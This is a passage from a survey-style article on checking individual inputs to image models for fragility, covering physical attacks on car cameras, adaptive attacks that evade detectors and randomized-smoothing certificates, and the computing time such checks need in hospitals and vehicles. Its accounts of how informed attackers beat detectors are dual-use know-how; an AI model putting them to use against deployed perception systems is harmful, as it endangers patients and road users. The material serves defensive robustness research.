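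They then parked a car running OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, and put the lamp 3 metres from its camera. The area around a traffic cone darkened severely in 23.0% of frames, and the display showed neither the planned path nor the blocked-path warning that it had shown without the flashes. The car did not move, so the test does not show how it would have driven. In simulation, the effect was strong only at night and dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, which a car at 30 mph covers in three quarters of a second.

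Turning HDR off would not be safe, because HDR can also counter an attack. In a bench test in *SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on camera processing, a steady laser hid a stop sign from a detector, and HDR restored the detection. Domeke and colleagues instead propose discarding any exposure that is inconsistent with the others before the camera merges them. In a controlled night-time test, this method detected all 756 corrupted exposures and rejected no clean ones, but they have not tried it inside a commercial camera.

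### The record of real incidents

All the attacks above took place in experiments, and none of these works documents a deliberate attack of this kind causing a crash on a public road. Apruzzese and colleagues found none either when they searched the AI Incident Database in 2023. The Drive's article on Burbano and colleagues' readable signs, *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026), describes the signs as not necessarily a danger to existing vehicles yet.

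Investigators would be more likely to find a sticker than a hospital would be to find an altered scan, because the sticker may still be on the sign after the crash. An attack with a lamp or projector might leave no trace.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that unintended perception errors have already contributed to real accidents. In their tests, fog and low sun reduced stop-sign detection the most. *PaniCar* (2025) starts from 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles, and finds that flashing emergency lights can push a detector's confidence below the threshold for reporting an object. This is a possible cause of such crashes, but an experiment on detectors cannot establish that it caused any of those 16.

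### What a check on each frame would catch

Suppose a car sees a stop sign in 20 frames, and 19 of its detections are fragile. If the car remembers signs and needs only one robust detection to register this one, an attacker who stays within the perturbation budget cannot hide it. A check that raised an alarm at every fragile frame would produce 19 alarms about a sign that was safe from this attack. But an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign may need only one fragile frame of an empty roadside. An engineer would therefore have to set the rule for combining frames separately for each function, and would need to know how the tracker and planner use each detection.

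The stickers change the image by far more than the usual limits allow. Suppose a stop sign fills 40 by 40 pixels and stickers cover a tenth of it, or 160 pixels with three color values each. If the stickers change each value by 0.5, the $\ell_\infty$ size of the change is 16 times the common limit of 8/255. The $\ell_2$ size is $\sqrt{480 \times 0.5^2} \approx 11$, or 22 times the common limit of 0.5. A certificate for the untouched sign at either limit would not cover this change.

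As with readable signs, the check would examine an image that the attacker had already altered. A pattern that works across many sizes, angles and levels of brightness will probably also withstand a change of a few grey levels and pass the check, though a weaker pattern might not. If stickers hid the sign in only half the frames, many of the other frames could lie near the decision boundary, and the check might flag them. None of these studies measured input margins, so how often this would happen is unknown.

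For depth and steering, engineers would first have to decide what counts as a changed decision. A distance estimate has no classes, and almost any change to the image will alter the estimate slightly. Engineers could count only errors large enough to make the car brake or swerve, but that threshold depends on the car's speed and on the distance to the vehicle behind, which the check cannot determine from one frame.

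## Whether a check survives an attacker who knows it is there

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from attacks designed to fool only the model. Attackers may learn that a hospital or carmaker also checks each input. They can then look for an input that the model gets wrong and the check passes, which is called an adaptive attack.

An attacker who knows about an exact check can beat it only by exceeding the perturbation budget, because any successful attack within the budget lands too close to the decision boundary to pass, as the opening section showed. But real checks only estimate the margin or prove part of what an exact check would show. If the check relies on an estimate, the attacker can also stay within the budget and search for an input where the estimate is wrong. A high detection rate on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that this search would be hard.

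### Ten detectors and an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten recently proposed methods for detecting attacked images. These methods look for signs of tampering rather than measure margins, but they face the same adaptive attacker. Carlini and Wagner tried attackers with different amounts of knowledge, from one unaware of the detector to one who knew all its settings, and found that the fully informed attacker could evade all ten methods.

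The table shows results for five of the methods on handwritten digits. The last column gives the average $\ell_2$ size of the change that an informed attacker needed.

| Method | Unaware attacks stopped | Change needed by an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 2.05 |
| Extra output class for attacked images | 98.5% | 2.26 |
| Separate network that spots attacked images | 98% | 2.31 |
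| Blurring the image first | 80% | no increase |
| Repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off | 75% | 3.68 |
| Comparison with the features of training images | no rate given | 3.81 |

The two methods that did best against the unaware attacker were among the weakest against the informed one. Both train a network on examples of attacked images. The informed attacker treated the classifier and the detector as one larger network and fooled it every time with changes only 10% to 13% larger than before.

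Switching off random parts of the network worked better. The detector runs the network about 30 times this way and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. They then redesigned the attack, and it succeeded 98% of the time. A developer who stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that the detector worked, so the strength of the evidence from a failed informed attack depends on how much effort went into the attack. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the successful attack needed changes five times as large as usual, but they were still invisible.

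Keeping the detector's settings secret gave little protection. An attacker who knew only the type of defence could train a copy on different data and attack that instead. Against the random method, 90% of digits altered to fool the copy also fooled the original, and 98% did when the attacker made the changes 15% larger.

### What a good detector would imply

Detecting an attack is closely linked to giving the right answer despite it, though researchers often assume that detection is easier. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$, but the classifier may be far too slow to use.

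Suppose a hospital has a detector that reads a certain scan correctly. If an attacker changes the scan by up to 8 grey levels per pixel, the system either still reads it correctly or flags it. Now suppose that an attacker changes the scan by at most 4 levels. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the altered scan and uses the answer if there is no flag.
2. If there is a flag, it searches all images within 4 levels of the altered scan for one that the detector accepts, and uses the answer for that image.

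The search must succeed, because the original scan is within 4 levels and the detector accepts it. It may find a different image $z$ first, but this does no harm. With $x$ for the original scan and $x'$ for the altered one,

$$\|x - z\| \le \|x - x'\| + \|x' - z\| \le 4 + 4 = 8.$$

The detector never gives a wrong answer within 8 levels of the original, so its answer for $z$ is correct. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors among the three copies but correct only one.

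Step 2 is impractical for a deep network because it requires searching an enormous number of images, so the proof doesn't rule out a good detector. The proof still matters because the slow classifier needs no extra training data. Tramèr points to evidence that robust classifiers are limited by a shortage of data rather than computing power, and nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust by letting it run longer. A claim to detect 90% of attacks at 8/255 without losing accuracy should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify 90% of images correctly under attack at 4/255. At the time, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data classified about 79% correctly at 4/255.

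Tramèr applied this comparison to 14 published detectors, and the claimed results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector's results implied 75% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks, which Tramèr used as a proxy for the worst case. Even an adaptive test could be too weak. One team reported good results on handwritten digits with a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another.

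Conversely, if a classifier is right about an image and everything within $\epsilon/2$ of it, adding an exact check at radius $\epsilon/2$ produces a detector that is robust to changes of up to $\epsilon$ on that image. However, the system also flags every untouched image that isn't locally robust. With an exact check at 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench could withstand changes of up to 16/255 on about 74% of photographs, but it would give no answer for most of the others even without an attack.

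### An attack aimed at the logit margin

Ngnawé and colleagues compared the logit margins of attacked images with the threshold for flagging an image. For each model, the table gives the logit margin that 99% of attacked images stayed below and the threshold that catches 95% of non-robust test images at 8/255. The first model has the largest difference between the two values. The other two had the attacked images that came closest to the threshold, as a proportion of it.

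| CIFAR-10 model | Logit margin of attacked images | Threshold for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with standard adversarial training | 0.06 | 11.04 |
| Vision transformer | 1.64 | 3.01 |
| Most robust model tested | 1.32 | 2.02 |

The check would have flagged nearly all of these images, but the attack stopped just past the boundary. An attacker with budget left would keep going. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for this, which makes the model more confident in its wrong answer. Many standard attacks also keep increasing the model's error until they use up the budget, so an attacker might produce large logit margins without knowing about the check.

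Pushing an image further past the boundary doesn't always get it past the check. In the linear tumour example from the opening section, the total for the untouched image is 2 and its margin is 0.02. An attacker with a budget of 0.03 can bring the total down to −1. A check with a radius of 0.03 flags every total between −3 and 3, so it catches the attack. But suppose the total fell four times as fast once it was below zero. The last 0.01 of the change would then take it to −4, and the check would pass the image even though the boundary was only 0.01 away.

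A deep network may have many such places. Margin consistency would rule them out, but Ngnawé and colleagues measured it on ordinary test photographs and report no attack aimed at the score. An adaptive attacker would look for images that break margin consistency.

Tramèr's comparison gives no reason to distrust the score. On the most robust model, the check would leave only about 57% of untouched photographs both correctly classified and unflagged. Even if it caught every attack at 8/255, this would imply a classifier with about 57% robust accuracy at 4/255, less than the 67.7% the same model already achieves at 8/255. The claim is modest because the check flags so many untouched images. The check still needs an adaptive test, because the comparison shows only that the claim is plausible.

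Ngnawé and colleagues designed the score to find fragile inputs, not to detect attacks, so it is most useful if the check runs before an attacker can alter the image. A hospital could calculate the score next to the scanner and attach it to the scan in a form nobody could change later. An attacker who altered the file on its way to the model could not then tune the changes to pass the check. A car doesn't have this option, because the attacker alters the sign itself before the camera records it.

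### Strong certificates for wrong answers

A certificate doesn't depend on an estimate of the margin, so an attacker has no estimation error to exploit. The attacker can still change the input by more than the certified radius. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed that such a change can look natural, and that the resulting image can receive a strong certificate for the wrong answer.

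The attack targeted models protected by randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. The table compares the average certified $\ell_2$ radius of untouched images with that of attacked images that the model misclassified.

| Images | Noise level $\sigma$ | Untouched | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
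| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images had larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this is true only at the lowest noise level. To save computing time, they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong answers for each ImageNet photograph, so a more thorough attack might have done better.

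The CIFAR-10 results count against treating a larger radius as a sign that an answer is more trustworthy. At a noise level of 0.50, a rule that accepted only radii above 0.5 would probably reject about half of the untouched photographs and accept most of the attacked ones. A stricter threshold would do more harm to honest users than to this attacker.

Ghiasi and colleagues stress that these certificates are all correct, because the original photograph lies outside the certified radius. The radii are small enough that an attacker has many ways to change an image by more than the radius. In medicine, the operator can't choose a much larger radius, because it has to stay below the smallest change that matters for the diagnosis.

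Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Et Tu Certifications* that a certificate can also help an attacker, because it gives a minimum size for any successful change and so narrows the search. Their attack used this to find the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and it reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. They tested it mainly on models protected by randomized smoothing, and also on small digit-reading networks with a different kind of certificate.

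An attack counted as successful only if the altered image received its own certificate, since an operator would probably investigate an image without one. But a certificate with any radius above zero was enough. A system that acts only on decisions certified at a fixed radius would be harder to fool, because the attacker would have to push the image further past the decision boundary.

Cullen and colleagues want operators to keep certificates and the vote shares behind them confidential. This would help against an attacker who can only send images to the system and read the replies. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate the certificates anyway. On a 1-Lipschitz network, anyone who can see the class scores can calculate a certificate with one subtraction and one division, so the operator would have to hide the scores as well. Secrecy is also a problem in a hospital, where a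 doctor may want to know why the system declined to read a scan.

### Detectors for scans and street scenes

The medical results look much better than Carlini and Wagner's, but the attackers knew less. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) tested five detectors on the same types of lung, breast and brain images that several of the same researchers had attacked in earlier work. Two were neural networks trained to tell attacked images from untouched ones, and the other three were simpler classifiers that used features from a neural network. The table shows each detector's accuracy on a mixture of untouched and attacked images, with a perturbation budget of 0.004 on the rescaled images.

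| Detector | Lung CT | Mammograms | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (neural network) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet (neural network) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.1% | 75.6% | 93.9% |
| Support vector machine | 92.6% | 74.4% | 83.9% |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

The attacker knew everything about the cancer classifier but did not try to fool the detector. The best two detectors on CT and mammography also belong to the type that scored 98% on handwritten digits and then failed against an informed attacker. Joel and colleagues cite evidence that attacked medical images are easier to detect than attacked photographs, because their features differ more from those of untouched images. That may be true of ordinary attacks, but an informed attacker would try to remove the difference.

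Tramèr's comparison makes the mammogram result look doubtful. The classifier was right about 76.4% of untouched mammograms, and the ResNet detector made no mistakes in the tests at a budget of 0.004. If the detector were as good against every attack of that size, a slow classifier could reach 76.4% at a budget of 0.002. In the earlier work, adversarial training reached only 63.4% at that budget. The CT and MRI results stand out less, because adversarial training worked better on those images.

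The study also compares detection with adversarial training, but the scoring favours detection. After the detector removed the images it judged attacked, the mammogram system scored 76.4%, compared with 66.6% for an adversarially trained model. The first score leaves out the attacked images that the detector removed, though it still counts untouched images removed by mistake, whereas the adversarially trained model had to classify every image. A patient whose scan was removed would still need a diagnosis.

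Small changes were harder to detect, but Joel and colleagues argue that this matters less because small changes also do less damage. But an adaptive attacker could look for a change of a size that does enough damage and still avoids detection. The researchers conclude that neither detection nor adversarial training gives full protection, and they want doctors to supervise these models closely.

There is much less evidence on street scenes. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) covers segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image as road, car, person and so on. A one-step attack reduced the share of correctly labelled pixels from 100% to 78% with a budget of 0.02, and to 49% with a budget of 0.10. This shows that the segmentation model is easy to attack, but the study gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for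 attacked scenes. During training, the detector's accuracy on held-out images was always 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0, which suggests that very few images were held out. Sharawy and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can get past many detectors, but they did not test their own detector against one.

### Noise, chance and attackers who do not adapt

Supporters of per-input checks can reply that most inputs don't come from an expert who has studied the check. Sensor noise and compression don't adapt to it, so results on ordinary inputs are the right evidence for these cases. However, an estimate of the smallest change that would flip the model's output may be a poor guide to the flips that noise or compression is likely to cause.

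The reply is also partly right about real attackers. Many of them choose the easiest method that works, as the evidence from phishing and spam suggested, and someone who downloads a standard attack may not know that a check exists. The digit detectors that stopped 98% of unaware attacks would have been useful against such a person. But a detector can also fail against an attacker who is unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner found that six of the ten methods they tested worked much less well than their developers had believed when the attacker used a stronger standard attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector with an extra output class had to wrongly flag 40% of untouched photographs to catch 70% of attacked ones.

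A check can make an informed attacker's task harder even if it doesn't prevent the attack. Fooling the random method took changes five times as large on CIFAR-10. Kalita and Singh's attack on their own consistency score evaded it, but rarely changed the model's answer at the same time. An attacker targeting a medical scan or a road sign may not bother with an attack that has to be larger or fails more often. An informed attacker might also trigger flags on purpose to harm the check's owner.

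How long attackers stay uninformed about a check depends partly on how it is sold. If a manufacturer puts the same model and check into thousands of cars, an attacker can buy one and experiment in private. A hospital that sets its own threshold using its own scans gives outsiders less to study, but Carlini and Wagner succeeded using copies trained on different data, which suggests that this would not protect the hospital for long.

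## Whether the check can run in the time available

The checks that are hardest for an informed attacker to fool also tend to need the most computing. A logit margin takes almost no extra computing once the model has made its decision, whereas a vote over 100,000 noisy copies of the input can take minutes. Whether that delay matters depends on how long the system can wait for an answer.

### How long each system can wait

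A camera that records 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 ms. If checking each frame takes longer than this, the check falls further behind with each one unless several processors share the work.

The car as a whole has a little more time. *COLA* (2023), which analyses delays in self-driving systems, gives a typical target of under 150 ms between an event, such as another car cutting in, and the driving decision. Human drivers typically take 700 to 1,500 ms. The 150 ms has to cover the sensor and all the existing software, so a check gets only what is left. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) uses tighter deadlines of 80 to 100 ms, which 99% of responses must meet.

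A driving model that responds too late can fail abruptly. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested several driving models with artificial delays. With up to 100 ms of extra delay, the models completed at least 91% of their routes. At 150 ms, collisions rose sharply, and at 200 ms the models completed at most 8.35% of routes and collided on 83% to 100% of them. A 100-step attack on each frame would take about 1.5 seconds on the assumptions below, far longer than these delays.

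Live endoscopy has similar limits. GI Genius marks possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy. According to Innolitics, which summarises device files from the FDA, it had to draw its marker within 120 ms and delay the video by no more than 5.75 ms. A per-input check could therefore briefly delay the marker, but not the video the doctor steers by. Innolitics lists longer delays for other products. SKOUT delayed the video by about 56 to 62 ms. MAGENTIQ-COLO had a median marker delay of 166 ms but an average of 850 ms, so some markers must have appeared much later than the typical one.

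A bedside heart monitor can probably wait longer, because the nurse it alerts needs time to arrive. The examples below assume it can wait two seconds. A screening mammogram that a radiologist will read later in the day can wait minutes or hours.

### What each check costs

Counting forward passes gives a rough comparison of checks that doesn't depend on the computer. Suppose one pass takes 5 ms, so a processor can complete six between camera frames. Each step of an attack needs a forward pass and a backward pass, which computes how changing each pixel would affect the model's error. A backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, so 100 steps take about as long as 300 forward passes.

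| Check | Forward passes | Time if run one after another | Camera frames arriving meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 1 | 5 ms | under 1 |
| Certificate from a 1-Lipschitz network | 1 | 5 ms | under 1 |
| One-step attack | 4 | 20 ms | under 1 |
| Randomized smoothing, 100 copies | 100 | 0.5 s | 15 |
| 100-step attack | 300 | 1.5 s | 45 |
| Katz and colleagues' monitor, 1,000 copies | 1,000 | 5 s | 150 |
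| Randomized smoothing, 100,000 copies | 100,000 | 500 s | 15,000 |
| Formal verification | no fixed number | seconds to a time-out | dozens or more |

The checks in the first two rows use the same pass that produces the decision, so they add almost no time. But a 1-Lipschitz certificate needs a specially designed network, which may be slower. The largest version of LipNeXt has two billion parameters, so one pass through it could take much longer than 5 ms.

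The one-step attack would also fit between frames. It reuses the forward pass that produced the decision, then adds one backward pass and a second forward pass to see whether the answer has changed. However, it tries only one altered image, so it can miss flips that a longer search would find.

Ngnawé and colleagues give speed as a reason to use the logit margin instead of the exact distance to the boundary between features. They say searching for the nearest boundary can take a second, compared with microseconds for the margin. This delay seems avoidable, because the slow part of the formula is the distance between each pair of classes' weights, which is the same for every image. A developer could calculate these distances once and store them. A model with 100 classes has 4,950 of them, and each image would then need only 99 divisions.

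### Running many copies at once

A graphics processor can run many copies of an image together as a batch. Suppose smoothing with one batch of 100 copies takes 25 ms (an invented figure) instead of half a second. Smoothing with 100,000 copies would then take 25 seconds instead of more than eight minutes.

Batching does not reduce the amount of computation. Checking every frame with 100 copies takes about a hundred times as many calculations as classifying the frame once, and the car has to supply the power and remove the heat. Batching also saves time only if the processor has spare capacity. If the processor already handles several cameras, the extra copies would compete with pedestrian detection for processing time.

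Batching speeds up an attack on a single image much less, because each step starts from the image that the previous step produced. A hundred steps would still take about 1.5 seconds. A clinic can use batching to attack 100 scans at once, which shortens the queue but doesn't make the check faster for any one patient.

### Measured times

Published timings for defences are scarce. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023) write in *Safety-critical computer vision* that researchers rarely analyse how much computation attacks and defences require, although defending a model consistently takes a significant amount.

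For randomized smoothing, *RRISE* (2026) cites a measurement by Cohen and colleagues of about 110 seconds per image on an RTX 2080 Ti, a desktop graphics card. With the usual 100,000 copies, that is 1.1 ms per copy, about a fifth of the time assumed in the table. At this speed, one card could certify 500 images in 15 hours, so a clinic that doesn't need immediate answers could certify every image it takes. Full-resolution mammograms would take longer because they have many more pixels than the photographs used in most of this research. A car travelling at 30 mph would cover almost 1.5 kilometres before the check on one frame finished.

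The time formal verification takes is harder to summarise, because it depends on the image as well as the network. One set of problems in the 2025 verification competition used networks designed to run inside computer systems, and Kaulen and colleagues list many proofs in that set that took about 6 to 25 seconds. One program took between 6.6 and 7.5 seconds on more than a dozen of these problems. This narrow range suggests that much of the time went on starting up, which a program left running would do only once. But some problems in the competition ended undecided, so an operator can't count on the check finishing.

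Timings from a large graphics card can understate how long a check would take on a vehicle's smaller computer. In *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026) timed a defence that cleans each image with a diffusion model before classification. They ran it on an A100, a data-centre card, and on a Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer used in robots and drones. On small CIFAR-10 photographs, it took 1.3 seconds on the A100 and 4.7 on the Jetson, about four times as long. On larger photographs of faces, it took 11 seconds on the A100 and 214 on the Jetson, about nineteen times as long. This defence repairs images instead of checking margins, but a smoothing certificate also runs a network many times and could slow down in the same way.

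### Sending only doubtful inputs to the slower check

As Ngnawé and colleagues suggest, an operator could run the cheap check on every input and the expensive one only on inputs that the first check flags. If the cheap check takes time $c_1$, the expensive one takes $c_2$, and the first check flags a share $q$ of inputs, the average time is

$$\bar{c} = c_1 + q\,c_2.$$

With a 5 ms pass, a 1.5-second attack and 10% of inputs flagged, the average time per input is $5 + 0.1 \times 1{,}500 = 155$ ms. That is about a tenth of the time needed to attack every input, and no clinic would notice the delay. It is still almost five times too slow to check every camera frame. To bring the average down to 33 ms, the check would have to flag fewer than 2% of frames.

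The 10% figure is also optimistic. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, a threshold that catches 95% of non-robust inputs would flag roughly 40% of the test photographs, including false positives. The average time would then be about 600 ms. An operator could reduce this by attacking only the inputs just below the threshold and treating those with very small margins as fragile without attacking them.

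The second check can remove false flags, but it isn't run on the fragile inputs that the first check passed. Since an attack can fail to find a flip that exists, only a proof or certificate can safely clear a flag.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) applies the same idea to certificates. It uses a proxy certificate that needs little compute where it can, and otherwise falls back on one that needs much more, such as randomized smoothing. The proxy's guarantee is marginal, meaning it limits the error rate across inputs as a group, while an ordinary certificate applies to one input. For a hospital, this brings back the problem that led people to ask for certificates, since the errors could fall on the patients with unusual scans.

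In driving, the slowest cases matter more than the average. If the check flags 10% of frames, those frames take 1,505 ms each and the rest take 5 ms. The check would miss a deadline judged at the 99th percentile by a wide margin, because that percentile falls among the slow frames whenever more than 1% are flagged. Even if it flagged only one frame in a thousand, a slow frame would arrive every 33 seconds on average. An attacker could make this worse by creating scenes that trigger the slow check.

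*Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes planning for the average time as unsafe and planning for a fixed worst case as too pessimistic. It recommends bounding the probability that a task overruns and matching that bound to the failure rate the safety goal allows. An engineer could also stop the second check at the deadline so that it doesn't delay the rest of the system. Any frame whose check didn't finish would then stay flagged, and the car would have to respond without knowing whether the flag was false.

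Sometimes the car could instead act on the decision immediately and let the slow check finish in the background. Suppose it first reads a stop sign from 50 metres away at 30 mph. After 1.5 seconds it has travelled 20 metres and is 30 metres from the sign, about twice the distance it needs to stop. A late result would therefore still be useful for a sign, as long as the processor had room for the extra work, but not for a pedestrian who had just stepped into the road.

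### Certificates from fewer copies

Most of the copies in a smoothing certificate serve to make the radius as large as possible. An operator who only needs to know whether a decision is robust at one chosen radius can often stop after far fewer copies.

With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a confidence of 99.9%, the number of copies needed to certify a radius $r$, if every copy gets the same answer, is

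$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln \Phi(r/\sigma)}.$$

Here $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a radius of 0.5 takes 301 copies and a radius of 0.25 takes 40, plus a few more beforehand to find the leading class. At 1.1 ms per copy, 40 copies take 44 ms, which would be fast enough for some uses. But a radius of 0.25 would offer very little protection, because for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it covers a change of only about a sixth of a grey level if every pixel changes equally.

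When the copies disagree, the operator needs more of them, but can't know how many in advance. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) tests a small batch first, then certifies the decision, stops because success looks unlikely, or draws a much larger batch. Each extra look at the results raises the risk of a false certificate, so the statistics have to allow for it. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however often the operator looks at the results. The operator can therefore stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, with the same guarantee as the standard method.

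Other researchers accept a smaller radius in return for speed. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) chooses the number of copies separately for each image, which made certification more than three times faster but reduced the radius by 0.05. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) found that using 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly reduces the radius by only about 20%.

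Using fewer copies reduces the radius less when some copies disagree, which can explain why that result looks better than the earlier example. In that example all the copies agreed, and cutting 100,000 copies to 1,000 reduced the radius from 0.95 to 0.62. If 1% of the copies get a different answer, again with $\sigma = 0.25$, the same cut reduces the radius from 0.57 to about 0.49, a loss of 14%. Disagreement limits the radius however many copies the operator uses, so extra copies add less.

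Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with calculations on the model's output probabilities. They report almost ten times less computation per image and stronger certificates than standard smoothing. *RRISE* estimates the radius with a surrogate model, which does not in itself prove that the model is robust within that radius.

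If these reductions applied to the 110-second measurement, a tenth as many copies would cut the time to 11 seconds, and a hundredth as many would cut it to 1.1 seconds. A 1.1-second check would be fast enough for the heart monitor, which has two seconds available, but about 33 times too slow to check every camera frame.

### Detectors built for speed

Some researchers have tried to make detection fast enough for live use by designing the detector, or the chip it runs on, for speed. These detectors look for signs of an attack and do not measure the input margin, so they are more an alternative to a per-input check than a faster version of it.

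*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) records which of a network's internal units contribute most to each answer and combines these records into a typical path for each class. The detector flags an image classified as a stop sign, for example, if the units it activates differ too much from the typical path for stop signs. In ordinary software, this check took 15.4 times as long as classification on AlexNet, an early eight-layer image network, and 50.7 times as long on the deeper ResNet50.

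Gan and colleagues then designed chip additions that could do some of this work while the network was still running. The table shows the total time for classification and detection as a multiple of the time for classification alone.

| Version of Ptolemy | AlexNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 12.3 | 195.4 |
| Mixed | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Simplified, traced backwards | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Fastest, traced during classification | 1.02 | 2.1 |

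The headline 2% of extra time comes from the fastest version on AlexNet, the shallower network. On ResNet18, the same version roughly doubles the time, from 5 ms to about 10.5 ms in the running example, which would still fit between frames. The most accurate version would take almost a second. Some of that version's extra time is avoidable, at least on AlexNet, where Gan and colleagues found that tracing only the last three layers was almost as accurate as tracing all eight and took about 1.1 times as long as classification.

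They also attacked the detector using knowledge of how it works, and its accuracy fell as the attack imitated more of the network's layers. The rule for choosing units is not smooth enough for gradients, so they could not attack the path directly and used an approximation. A better attack might be more effective, as Carlini and Wagner's second attempt on the random detector was.

*AD²*, a faster detector from February 2026, needs no special chip. It examines images from three cameras at two successive moments and looks for inconsistencies between neighbouring views or between the two moments. It takes 0.16 ms per instance on a Quadro RTX 5000, a workstation graphics card. The simulated car took a new set of images every 50 ms, so detection would use about 0.3% of the available time.

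The detector classified all 4,450 test examples correctly, but it had trained on the same three attacks, which blurred the images, covered them with coloured strips or added ghost objects. The attackers did not know about the detector. A method trained only on normal images could partly separate the blurred images from normal ones, but not the other two kinds, so this speed may depend on knowing the attack in advance. The simulator also waited for the driving model to respond, so the driving tests couldn't show any harm from delay.

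The *AD²* experiments do count against checking only some sets of images, which is another way to save time. Blurring one set in every 11, or about two a second, lowered one driving model's score from 100 to 36 on the single route tested. A check that examined every tenth set would examine a blurred one at most once in every 110 sets, or once every 5.5 seconds.

Repairing images can also become much faster, with some loss of accuracy. Pikoulis and colleagues cut the time to clean a small photograph on the Jetson from 4.7 seconds to 0.22 by taking fewer cleaning steps, and to 0.14 with a smaller network. Accuracy under the standard PGD attack was 82% with the larger network but 64% with the smaller one. Another of their methods, designed for road scenes, processes 17 frames a second, which is too slow for a 30-frame-per-second camera, although they describe it as real time.

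### Costs paid before deployment

A check that runs quickly during use may require much more computing beforehand. The logit margin, for example, is useful only on an adversarially trained model. An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass. If the developer first attacks each training image for ten steps, each of those steps needs another forward and backward pass. Training then takes about 11 times as much computing, so a network that would have trained in a day takes about 11 days.

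Fitting the threshold takes much less computation. At 1.5 seconds per attack, a hospital could attack 500 of its own scans in 12.5 minutes. Fitting separate thresholds for ten diseases, at 500 scans each, would take about two hours. The hospital would have to repeat this after every retraining, but the computing would probably cost less than the staff time needed to collect the scans and check the result.

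Certificates also require preparation. Lin and colleagues note that smoothing often relies on training with added noise, which takes more computing and can make the model less accurate on clean images. A proxy certificate must be calibrated against the slower certificate it replaces. At 110 seconds per image, a hypothetical calibration set of 1,000 images would take about 31 hours on one card. A hospital could do this over a weekend, and a carmaker could do it once for a whole fleet that uses the same model.

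The developer may also have to show that the check itself is reliable. Meyers and colleagues interpret the safety standards for electronic systems as requiring each component to meet the permitted failure rate on its own. Under that interpretation, a fast detector would not make up for a model that fails too often, and they question whether a system that relies on a detector for its safety would comply.

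## What happens after an input is flagged

Flagging an input protects people only if the response is safer than acting on the model's answer. The flag gives little guidance on how to respond, because a fragile decision may well be correct and probably nobody has tampered with the input.

### How many inputs would need other handling

Suppose a system checks 1,000 inputs, of which 300 are non-robust. If its threshold catches 95% of the non-robust inputs, the system flags 285 and misses 15. If it also wrongly flags 14% of the 700 robust inputs, that adds 98 false flags, for a total of 383. The operator must then find another way to handle 38% of all inputs, or about 11 frames every second for a camera that records 30.

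The 14% is typical of the better CIFAR-10 models that Ngnawé and colleagues tested. The 30% roughly matches the share of those models' answers that were correct but fragile. It is on the low side because some of the wrong answers were probably fragile too. Both figures come from small everyday photographs, so they only illustrate the scale of the problem for scans and road scenes. On a model without adversarial training, the check would flag nearly all 1,000 inputs.

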